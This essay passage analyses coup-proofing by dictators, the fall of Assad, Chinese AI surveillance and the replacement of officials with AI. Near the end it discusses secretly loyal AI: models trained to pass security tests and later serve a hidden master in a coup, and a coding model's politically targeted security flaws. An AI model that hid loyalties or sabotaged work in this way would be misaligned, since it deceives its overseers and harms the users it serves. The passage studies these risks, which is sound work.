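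In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge compares North with South Vietnam from 1963 to 1975, and Iran with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Talmadge argues that authoritarian regimes waste military power when they face a serious threat of a coup, while regimes that face no such threat and have ambitious goals abroad often train and command their armies much as democracies do. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and relaxed their political control of the army. In South Vietnam, officers overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963, and later leaders had good reason to fear the same.

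Iraq is the most useful case because its practices changed during a single war, which allows a comparison of one army with itself and removes many differences between countries. At first Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty and restricted their training and communication, and the army performed poorly. When he realized that he might lose power if Iran won, he began to promote on merit and encouraged commanders to train and communicate. The army improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988, but better organization was only one of several possible causes. Quinlivan describes a meeting in March 1987 at which the regime also decided to use more gas and to expand the Republican Guard, which grew from about seven brigades to 28.

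### Rebellion and poorer intelligence

Coup-proofing can also raise the risk of revolt. Sudduth describes a 2011 study of sub-Saharan Africa in which Philip Roessler found that when rulers excluded rival ethnic groups from government, those groups became less likely to stage a coup but more likely to start a civil war. People outside the government have less access to the troops and offices needed for a coup. But former insiders know how the state works and can organize a rebellion, and the government loses local allies who would have warned of one.

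This is close to the definition of an exchanged threat, because the same groups become less dangerous in one way and more dangerous in another. But rulers don't exclude groups at random. If they exclude those they already suspect of plotting, some of the later rebellions might have happened anyway. Roessler's finding also doesn't explain why a ruler would accept the exchange. He assumed that a civil war threatens a ruler's power less than a coup does, and McMahon and Slantchev object that he didn't explain why it would.

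Powell (2017) argues that coup-proofing should raise the risk of civil war more when the threat of a coup is more serious. A ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to send the best troops away from the capital, so rebels elsewhere face weaker opposition. In this view, a parallel force alone does not make rebellion more likely, and a ruler secure enough to use it against rebels may lower the risk of a coup without raising the risk of civil war.

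Discontented officers may also rebel. Inkstick reports research by Theodore McLauchlin, who found that regimes built around one person are especially prone to revolts by breakaway parts of the army. Officers the ruler keeps away from the capital can't easily seize it, but they may be able to prepare a rebellion out of sight.

In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Chestnut Greitens describes a similar conflict in the design of security agencies. A ruler who mainly fears a coup creates several competing agencies and staffs them from a narrow, trusted group. Competing agencies are less likely to share what they know, and agents from one social group have fewer contacts in the rest of society, so these agencies get poorer intelligence about the population and use more indiscriminate violence. Greitens's main cases are Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. In Taiwan, Chiang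 Kai-shek's government unified its agencies in the 1950s, and repression became less violent as intelligence improved. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos moved towards fragmented agencies, and violence increased.

Changes within one country are better evidence than a comparison of Taiwan with the Philippines, but the threats to each regime changed too. Marcos faced a growing communist insurgency, which could have made repression more violent however the security forces were organized. Quinlivan also sees an advantage in agencies competing for the ruler's favour, which helps to keep them loyal and active.

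### Conditions that weaken the dilemma

McMahon and Slantchev argue that the guardianship dilemma is less severe than it looks. A general who seizes power inherits the rebels or invaders along with it, so a serious outside threat makes a coup less attractive. In their model the army has a strength s, which combines the general's competence with the resources the ruler supplies. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). An outside threat has strength T, and the army defeats it with probability s/(s + T). To the general, ruling is worth 1, death or prison is worth 0, and serving the present ruler is worth b. Attempting a coup costs c. The general stays loyal if

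T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

McMahon and Slantchev use b = 0.25 and c = 0.3 in their graphs. With those values, the strongest army that stays loyal has a strength of about 2.19 if T is 1, and 4.48 if T is 4. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always avoid a coup, and can safely have a stronger army when the threat is greater. When only the general knows the size of the threat, the ruler has to guess it and can get the army's strength wrong. The table shows what happens if the ruler builds the strongest army that would be loyal under the guess.

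| Ruler's guess | Actual threat | Army's strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.19 | Loyal, with a 69% chance of defeating the threat |
| 1 | 4 | 2.19 | Loyal, with a 35% chance of defeating the threat |
| 4 | 4 | 4.48 | Loyal, with a 53% chance of defeating the threat |
| 4 | 1 | 4.48 | Attempts a coup, with an 82% chance of success |

Coup-proofing can reduce both dangers in this model. If it raises the cost of a coup from 0.3 to 0.4, the strongest army that stays loyal when facing the smaller threat has a strength of 3.34 instead of 2.19, and its chance of victory rises from 69 to 77 percent. Choosing generals from groups that benefit more from the regime has a similar effect. But the model assumes that these measures do not make the army fight worse, and a ban on joint training probably would.

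Some evidence suggests that a common enemy keeps officers loyal. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states. But Curtis Bell and Sudduth, studying the years from 1950 to 2011, found that an ongoing civil war made coup attempts more likely, though less likely to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev's model treats foreign and domestic enemies alike, so it does not explain this difference without further assumptions.

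McMahon and Slantchev also doubt that rulers must choose between loyal and competent officers. A competent general needs fewer resources to be as strong as an incompetent one, so he costs the ruler less. If Saddam Hussein had preferred incompetent officers whenever he felt safe, we would expect him to have removed his best commanders after the war with Iran. The two traced 27 members of the high command of 1987 and 1988 and found that most had kept their careers. By about 1990 or 1991, 11 held the same position, 8 had been promoted, 2 had died, 2 had retired, and the fate of 4 was unknown. But Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so Saddam had only two years of peace in which to remove commanders.

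Some coup-proofed regimes have lasted for decades. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, revolts broke out in the south and in the Kurdish north, and some regular soldiers joined in. Baghdad stayed quiet. Republican Guard brigades were in or near the city, the police stayed at their posts, and the regime kept control of the food supply. The forces that protected Saddam Hussein from a coup also helped him survive a revolt, so guarding against the first did not leave him more exposed to the second. He remained in power until an American-led invasion in 2003.

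Other rulers avoid the dilemma by sharing power. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable because their leaders had to trust military commanders during the fighting, and this long history together makes promises to share power credible after victory. Not every ruler has this option, and movements that survive a long war may be unusually cohesive to begin with, but these regimes show that an army can be strong without being much of a danger to its own government.

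### The fall of Assad

Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria for thirty years, and in 2000 his son Bashar inherited the presidency and the coup-proofed army. An uprising in 2011 grew into a civil war. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, but the elite units around Damascus held together and no coup removed the president. The regime still ran short of reliable troops and came to depend on Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from September 2015, Russian air power. With their help it recaptured eastern Aleppo in 2016 and controlled most of the country by 2020.

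On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took most of Aleppo within three days and Hama on 5 December. On 8 December they entered Damascus, and Assad fled to Russia. Much of the army had retreated or gone home with little fighting.

The army was in poor condition. Years of war had killed many of its best soldiers, and the collapse of the currency had made army pay nearly worthless. Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise on 4 December, a week after the attack began. His allies were also much weaker than before. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders that autumn.

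The army was already losing ground in 2015, before Russia intervened, which suggests that stronger foreign support might have saved the regime again. But Russian aircraft also bombed the rebels in 2024, and bombing can't hold a city if its garrison leaves. In 2012 the regime had held central Damascus without the Russian air force, so a more willing army might at least have gained time for allies to send help. Foreign support and a willing army seem to have been partial substitutes, and by late 2024 Assad had too little of either. A single case can't establish how much each contributed.

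Coup-proofing alone cannot explain the timing of the Syrian regime's collapse, since the regime had been coup-proofed for decades. It may help explain why the regime depended on allies. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers who have weakened their armies to prevent coups compensate with alliances and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Syria had done both, although it had officially given up its chemical weapons in 2013. Relying on allies exposed the regime to wars it did not control, and Iran and Hezbollah could fail together because they had the same enemy. But the long civil war and the ruined economy would have damaged almost any army, coup-proofed or not.

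The speed of the collapse fits a danger that Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* adds to the usual account, which is that soldiers can betray a ruler by refusing to fight a revolt as well as by staging a coup. Paine thinks rulers have most to fear from competent armies, which can often survive a change of regime. That part of the argument fits Syria less well, because its army was not competent and the new government dissolved it. Tunisia offers a clearer link between coup-proofing and desertion. According to research that Sudduth reviews, President Ben Ali had kept the army small and poor while favouring the police, so its officers had little to lose by abandoning him when a mass uprising came in January 2011.

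Quinlivan suggested in 1999 that an offer of survival would weaken support for Iraq's regime more than a threat of destruction. Soldiers and policemen who expected revenge would fight on but might give up if they could do so safely. In 2024 Syria's rebels reassured religious minorities and promised safety to soldiers who surrendered. As each city fell, the remaining garrisons had less reason to think resistance would succeed. Elite units near Damascus could deter officers from attempting a coup, but they couldn't make the soldiers in Aleppo and Hama stay and fight.

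## Predictive surveillance in China

A ruler who stops a revolt before it starts doesn't have to depend on soldiers being willing to fight it. China's government has invested heavily in this kind of prevention. The country has about 400 million surveillance cameras, according to Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with the political scientists Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan. Police forces have also bought software that recognizes faces in the footage, and the records of those purchases are some of the best evidence on whether surveillance reduces unrest.

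### Facial recognition and local protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in the country between 2014 and 2020, which a global database had extracted from news reports. Among the contracts, the researchers identified 28,023 between public security agencies and makers of facial-recognition software. One of these, from a city police department in Heilongjiang in 2018, called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

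Police bought more of this software after unrest in their prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city). When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks.

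Finding out whether the software then reduced unrest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the police's control. They used 18 weather measurements to estimate how much unrest the conditions in each prefecture would encourage when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police software cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both software and cameras cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference.

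Software bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that facial recognition was simply a sign of a well-run local government. However, the estimate is imprecise, and two of its four versions narrowly miss the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. In average weather, prefectures also had more unrest when they had more software and cameras combined, perhaps because the police bought both when they expected trouble.

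The study mostly concerns events that did not threaten the regime. China's government permits protests of limited size, as Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) explain, but it worries about any that could grow into a national movement against the ruling party. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Surveillance also competes with the army for money. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. If the total budget is fixed, spending more to prevent revolt could weaken the country's defense against invasion. Software that lets the police hire fewer officers would ease this conflict, but Law says it is unclear whether AI has lowered the total cost much.

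### The calibration dilemma

Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, but predicting who will join the next one is a different task. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but doubt that it can search a whole population for future rebels. Such a system gives each person a risk score, and the regime has to choose the score at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police accuse many innocent people, who may turn against the regime, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that "better AI" can't remove it, because real threats are so rare.

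In a population of 10 million that includes 100 plotters, a system that catches 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will accuse 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police raise the threshold until the system wrongly flags only 0.01 percent, it will accuse about 1,000 innocent people but might miss 20 plotters. The last row of the table shows a better system, which catches 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.001 percent of everyone else.

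| System | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people accused | Plotters as a share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99 | 1 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| High threshold | 80 | 20 | About 1,000 | 7% |
| Better system | 99 | 1 | About 100 | 50% |

The better system misses no more plotters than the first and accuses a thousandth as many innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim is therefore too strong. Moving the threshold of any one imperfect system reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a more accurate system can reduce both, much as extra enzymes let a cell reduce both the error and the fluctuation in its energy supply. Plotters are harder to identify when they are rare, but it is still possible. For about half of the accused to be guilty, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the share of plotters in the population, here 0.001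 percent.

Repeated checks can approach that rate. Suppose the low-threshold system passes its 100,000 names to a second check that has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes. About 98 plotters and 1,000 innocent people would remain. A third such check would leave about 97 plotters and 10 innocent people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human review is a bottleneck. If an officer needed an hour for each name, the second check alone would occupy more than 50 officers for a year. AI agents could read the files much faster, but the checks would probably repeat some of the same mistakes. A dissident's harmless cousin might look suspicious every time because of the same phone calls and family ties, so repeated checks would leave more innocent people on the list than calculated.

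The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the police do next, because someone they only watch may never find out. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials already tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing anyone, and that a backlash is unlikely if only a small part of the population suffers. Roberts added that greater accuracy might strengthen surveillance by causing less resentment.

### Plotters who adapt and officials who cheat

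The table assumes that people behave the same way after the system arrives. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in practice people wear masks, use coded language, leave their phones at home and move from public posts to private chats. Suppose that 60 of the 100 plotters learn which behaviour the system looks for, and it now catches only 6 of them. The better system would then catch about 46 plotters in total instead of 99. Its operators might still believe that it catches 99 percent, because the plotters it missed would not appear in their records.

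The authorities could respond by looking for signs of evasion, but innocent people often show the same signs. Pan noticed that many women in China now wear sun masks that hide most of the face, probably for cosmetic reasons. A system that treated covered faces as suspicious would flag all of these women.

This contest resembles the one between KataGo and its attackers, except that a loss in Go is always visible, while a government may not know whom its surveillance has missed. Conspirators who give up their phones and avoid writing anything openly will recruit slowly, so surveillance can hold back a revolt even when it fails to identify the people planning it.

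Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to distort what they report, hiding alerts when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. The companies that sell the software also have reasons to overstate its accuracy. If local officials hid a third of the alerts, the leaders would hear of only 66 of the 99 plotters the better system had caught. More accurate software would not stop officials from distorting their reports, though the leaders might also use AI to watch them.

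Officials can also use a system for their own ends. During the pandemic, China gave people a health code of green, yellow or red, and a red code could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. In 2022, depositors in Henan province tried to protest after a corruption scandal at rural banks. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to keep them away. Officials could still use the codes to control people, but no longer to identify who was a risk to public health.

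### The end of zero-Covid

In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the Covid rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian rely most on these events, which they call "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until false alarms cause a backlash, then abruptly loosens it.

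But the government changed its threshold for infection, not its tolerance of dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves report that it detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests while it relaxed the health rules. Pan attributes the anger to lockdowns that disrupted daily life for much of the population. Errors in an algorithm were not the main cause, since a health code that made no mistakes would still have enforced the lockdowns.

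The government had other reasons to change course. On 11 November, two weeks before the largest protests, it had shortened quarantines and eased some other rules. The Omicron variant was spreading so easily that reported cases reached a record in late November despite the lockdowns. Mass testing had strained local budgets, and the economy was slowing. The protests may have hastened the decision, but the policy was probably failing anyway.

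The episode is better evidence of what surveillance can miss. Cameras and censors did not stop people from protesting in several cities at once. A blank sheet contains no forbidden words, and Law cites it as an example of how slowly the government can react to a new form of dissent. The protests led the ruling party to abandon a policy, but it stayed in power.

Prevention failed on a much larger scale in Iran. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, these didn't stop millions of people from joining an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Because the cameras were designed to enforce a dress code, the uprising is weak evidence of how well a system built to predict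 revolt would have worked. But it does show that a regime may still be able to use force when its surveillance fails.

### Hidden opinions and sudden revolts

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for people's habit of hiding what they really want. If most people pretend to support a government, not even its opponents can tell how many people oppose it, so a revolt can surprise everyone.

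Suppose ten people all secretly dislike their government. The first is willing to protest alone. The second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Once the first person goes out, all ten end up on the street. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first protests alone. Even a secret poll the day before would not have distinguished the two groups, because it would have shown all ten people opposing the government in both. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) gives East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as examples of quiet anger that suddenly brought down a regime.

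Surveillance could make such surprises more likely. If people are more afraid to protest, small protests become rarer while the reasons for them remain, much as putting out mild fires leaves fuel for severe ones. The government may also lose a source of information. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what local officials would rather hide. Fewer small protests would then mean a greater risk of a large revolt, an exchanged threat.

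Beraja and colleagues found less local unrest but did not test whether discontent was building up. It need not build up, since a government can deal with the grievances, as China did when it ended the lockdowns. A ruler can also prevent a cascade without predicting it. In the example, arresting the first person is enough to keep the other nine at home. That would be much less effective if a disaster or an unpopular policy made many people willing to go first.

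### Censored training data

Repression may also spoil the data that AI learns from. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that AI could weaken autocracies by confirming their rulers' illusions. In Farrell's later summary of the argument, officials whose careers depend on the data will falsify it, and a dictatorship has few critics to point out the resulting errors before they grow.

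The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea, which he calls the authoritarian data problem. A censorship program learns to recognize dissent from examples, but people in a repressive country avoid writing dissent, so there are few examples. A survey in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) found that 90.4 percent of 523 Chinese social media users censored themselves at least a little. Censorship also changes what a program learns from the text that remains. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The software learned very different associations with words such as democracy from the two sources.

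In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and a program that a Chinese social media company used to score how politically sensitive a post was. Farrell explains that adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the accuracy significantly.

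Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute, because people on Weibo use puns and coded words that are rare elsewhere. Law advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that the censors can't learn these terms from their posts. Human censors in China still make the final decision on ambiguous posts.

Newer AI systems probably suffer less from this problem than the program Yang tested. Large language models learn from text in many languages and can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context, without hundreds of labelled examples. Political restrictions can still make a model less useful. Pan was using the Chinese model DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and it deleted the entire conversation, including the ticket information. Roberts has found that it refuses to analyse some Chinese legal documents and gets others wrong. But Pan notes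 that anyone with a copy of such a model can retrain it to weaken the restrictions, as the police presumably could.

Besides public posts, governments can study people's private messages, purchases and movements, which may reveal opinions that people hide from their neighbours. Law describes what happened after a military parade in September 2025, where microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging service WeChat sent a colleague a private joke about immortality, and it never arrived. On public platforms, discussion of the subject spread briefly before censors suppressed it. The censors can evidently deal with a new subject, but a delay that is harmless with a joke might give a protest enough time to grow.

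According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China concentrates its censorship on posts that could lead to collective action and leaves much of the rest as a source of information. Authoritarian governments also accept petitions and hold opinion polls whose results only officials may read. One commenter on Farrell's post doubted that the Communist Party needs especially good data, because it has ruled since 1949 with the help of local informants, a loyal elite and close ties to the army.

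Censorship therefore makes opponents easier to silence but harder to understand. Foreign text and private data can reduce this loss of understanding but can't eliminate it, because people who know that the state reads their messages will be careful in private too, and because many people don't know what they would do in a crisis until one comes.

### AI for rulers and their opponents

China is no longer unusual in using AI this way. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report an index of digital repression that covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. Its average across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big part of the reason, though the index alone does not show how much of the rise was due to AI. AI agents can search through messages, bank records, locations and drone footage far faster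 than people can, and they are now cheap enough for poorer governments to afford.

Feldstein and Joshi also see benefits for opponents. In Hungary, the exposure of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful leader. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters using smartphones and social media forced leaders from office. These examples have more to do with the internet than with AI, and none of the three governments had surveillance comparable to China's.

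Roberts suggests a use that depends more directly on AI. China has suppressed most of the independent organizations that might once have investigated local governments. An individual with a few AI agents could now search millions of official documents for evidence of corruption or material for a court case, without meeting anyone. A plot that needs fewer people also gives the police fewer people to detect. If the 100 plotters in the earlier example became 10, a system with the same false-alarm rate would accuse ten times as many innocent people for each plotter it caught.

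The state still has far more money and data than its opponents, and it can block foreign models and require Chinese ones to censor their answers. Pan's main reason for optimism is that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so users can run and modify them on their own computers. She thinks that if the companies stopped publishing weights and complied with the government, citizens would find it very hard to use AI independently.

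## Rulers who replace officials and guards with AI

A ruler can learn through surveillance who is planning a revolt, but someone still has to act on the information. Dictators have always needed police officers, censors, analysts and clerks, any of whom might steal, lie, leak or plot. In their *Foreign Affairs* article "The AI Autocrat", Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that AI could let rulers do without many of these people but would make them dependent on the few engineers who keep the systems running.

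The most capable subordinates are often the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is well placed to stage a coup. So rulers have often preferred loyal mediocrities, whom Hannah Arendt called "crackpots and fools", and accepted a badly run state. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence tradeoff. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes two ways AI could help rulers avoid it. AI could watch subordinates so closely that a ruler can risk appointing capable ones, or it could do the subordinates' jobs.

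McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the tradeoff is as common as this suggests, but a simple example shows how it could arise. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone plots against the ruler. A capable security chief would miss one plot in ten, but has a 5 percent chance of attempting a coup. A mediocre chief would miss four in ten, but has only a 1 percent chance of attempting one. Surveillance halves the chance of betrayal.

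| Security chief | Risk from missed plots | Risk of betrayal | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Mediocre | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Capable, under surveillance | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Mediocre, under surveillance | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Software as good as the capable chief | 1% | r | 1% + r |

The ruler is safer with the mediocre chief unless there is surveillance, which makes the capable chief the safer choice. In the last row, r is the chance that someone who controls the software turns it against the ruler. The software is the safest choice if r is below 2.5 percent. Automation therefore wouldn't fail just because the ruler still depends on somebody. It would fail only if the new dependence were as dangerous as the old one, or so hard to judge that the ruler got r badly wrong.

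### Watching officials

China tried monitoring its local officials with a system called Zero Trust. According to Gunitsky, it compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well, but it was also a small trial. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it ran in only 30 counties and cities, and that most of the officials it caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. A government that needs its officials to run a county can't easily dismiss a large share of them, however good its evidence.

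Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects AI to make surveillance of officials more effective. Officials who object to an order can delay it, leak it or quietly fail to cooperate, because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. Governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records from previously separate systems. Leaders can therefore identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa worries mainly that this will harm democracy, which these officials help to protect, and wants new laws to protect their autonomy.

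In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, a reply in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Lian (2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because autocrats still rely on coercion and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Both arguments could be right about different situations. A ruler can punish one official who leaks a document to deter others, but if a third of the police stay at home, a list of their names is of little use that day. Zero Trust seems to have failed because the officials it monitored had collective influence that few of them had individually.

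Ending quiet resistance could also hurt the ruler. An official who delays an unpopular order, such as one to clear a street market, may prevent a riot. If surveillance makes every official obey immediately, the ruler's mistakes take full effect, and the ruler may not hear of them until people are protesting. Disobedience would fall, but the danger from bad orders would grow. The ruler could avoid trading one threat for another by letting officials object openly, but only if they believed objecting was safe.

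### Replacing them

In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Gunitsky and Schneier write that nobody has protested the war on Russian television since, partly because of tighter security and widespread fear. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, head of the state network RT, offered another explanation when she said that a growing number of RT's presenters were generated by AI. She was pleased that they needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes.

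AI presenters would not have stopped Ovsyannikova, who worked behind the camera and at a different network. Channel One could have ruled out such a protest only by automating the job of everyone with access to the studio. Replacing only the visible staff reduces the risk much less than the number of jobs replaced would suggest.

Some governments have announced much larger plans. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's work within two years. The Russian figure is a forecast and the Emirati one a target, so neither shows that AI can do the work. The effect on a ruler's security also depends on which officials are replaced. Clerks who renew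 driving licences have never been much of a threat to a ruler, so a government could automate all of their jobs without making a coup any less likely.

According to an essay on Schneier on Security, if AI replaced the officials who matter, an executive could change the behaviour of a whole government instantly, without having to replace its staff. So could anyone who took the executive's place. A coup normally succeeds only if the rest of the state accepts the new rulers. In Moscow in August 1991, plotters held the main ministries but failed after soldiers and officials refused to follow them. Software that obeys whoever holds the right credentials would not refuse. Replacing people with such software would therefore make a coup easier to complete, although it would be harder to start because fewer people would have access to the controls.

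### The engineers behind the system

Gunitsky and Schneier call the people who build, maintain and retrain these systems the "new digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and in AD 193 auctioned the throne. The engineers' work is too technical for the ruler to evaluate. They can decide which threats the system flags, how it presents them, and whose posts it suppresses, possibly without anyone in the palace noticing.

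Gunitsky illustrates the danger with the mutiny of June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow and Vladimir Putin depended on the security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would learn of such a march from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. The software's engineers could make a deal with the challenger and delay the alerts by a few hours. They would not have to attack the ruler themselves, just as the Praetorian Guard brought down Nero by abandoning him.

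This dependence is not entirely new, since human intelligence officers can also delay a warning. But a ruler can question an officer, compare the answers with those of a rival officer, and draw on a lifetime's experience of judging people. If a computer's alert comes late, the cause might be sabotage or an ordinary fault, and the ruler would have to ask an engineer which it was.

Unlike generals, engineers command no troops. As long as the guards are human, engineers who want to replace the ruler need an ally with soldiers, and anyone they approach might report them. Engineers who maintain machine guards don't need this ally. A ruler who has already automated surveillance, which lets engineers withhold warning of a coup, may therefore enable them to carry one out by automating the guards too.

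Gunitsky cites Russia's response when IT specialists began to leave after February 2022 as evidence that regimes already know how much they need them. The government offered them subsidized mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their employers from taxes. When Putin ordered a mobilization in September 2022, IT workers received waivers. An AI system needs only a few engineers, but Gunitsky argues that a regime can't know in advance which ones it will need or train replacements quickly, so it has to retain the whole pool.

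The waivers show that programmers were scarce, but not that the Kremlin feared them or depended on them for its security. They also covered some workers in banking, telecommunications and the media, and a wartime economy needs programmers for many ordinary purposes. Scarce workers can demand favours even from a ruler they couldn't overthrow. The example would be stronger if the favours had gone mainly to engineers who ran surveillance or military systems.

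### Suppliers abroad

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves and will have to rent it from foreign companies. Gunitsky's main example is the Emirates, where the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre on which the country's AI plans rely. American law would therefore govern part of the monarchy's state apparatus.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A state that had handed half of its operations to those models would have had to find a replacement immediately or stop that work. Clerks in Abu Dhabi have never needed Washington's permission to work, so such a state would be more dependent on foreign AI than it had been on the officials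 the AI replaced.

Rulers have made a similar trade-off before by hiring foreigners to protect them. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince hired Erik Prince's security company, for half a billion dollars, to recruit a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreigners have few local allies and little chance of ruling the country, so they are less likely to stage a coup. An American AI company has even less reason to overthrow an Emirati ruler. But the US government could threaten to cut off the service to win concessions, or cut it off for reasons unrelated to the ruler. The ruler gives up some risk of a coup but becomes vulnerable to another state's decisions, as Assad did by relying on Russia and Iran.

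A ruler can reduce this exposure by running a model with published weights on domestic computers. Nobody can switch it off from abroad, though the strongest models' weights are not published. The ruler must still trust how the supplier trained the model. Schneier (2026) quotes tests by the company Hirundo on Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model that writes software. The model was 19 percent more likely to produce an app that attackers could break into when the request mentioned a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. Its apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Asking for secure code did not solve the problem.

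Hirundo reports that these gaps disappeared after it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The company distributes the altered version, so it has an interest in the result, and the tests don't show that anyone intended the flaws. They might be a side effect of training the model to treat certain subjects as politically sensitive. The harm to a customer would be the same either way, and hard to notice, because an insecure app can otherwise work normally.

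### Secret loyalties

Someone could also build such a bias on purpose. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a particular person or group while hiding this from others with a legitimate role, including its developer. An outsider might create one by tampering with the training data. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, think the leaders of AI projects are the greatest danger. They describe military robots that pass every security test and, once in service, carry out a coup for the person who had them built.

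Davidson and colleagues distinguish secret loyalty from singular loyalty, in which AI openly obeys one leader. A dictator wants singularly loyal AI, which would let the dictator replace soldiers, officials and even the supporters of the original coup, and would make strikes much less effective. But a secretly loyal system would look just like a singularly loyal one until its real master used it.

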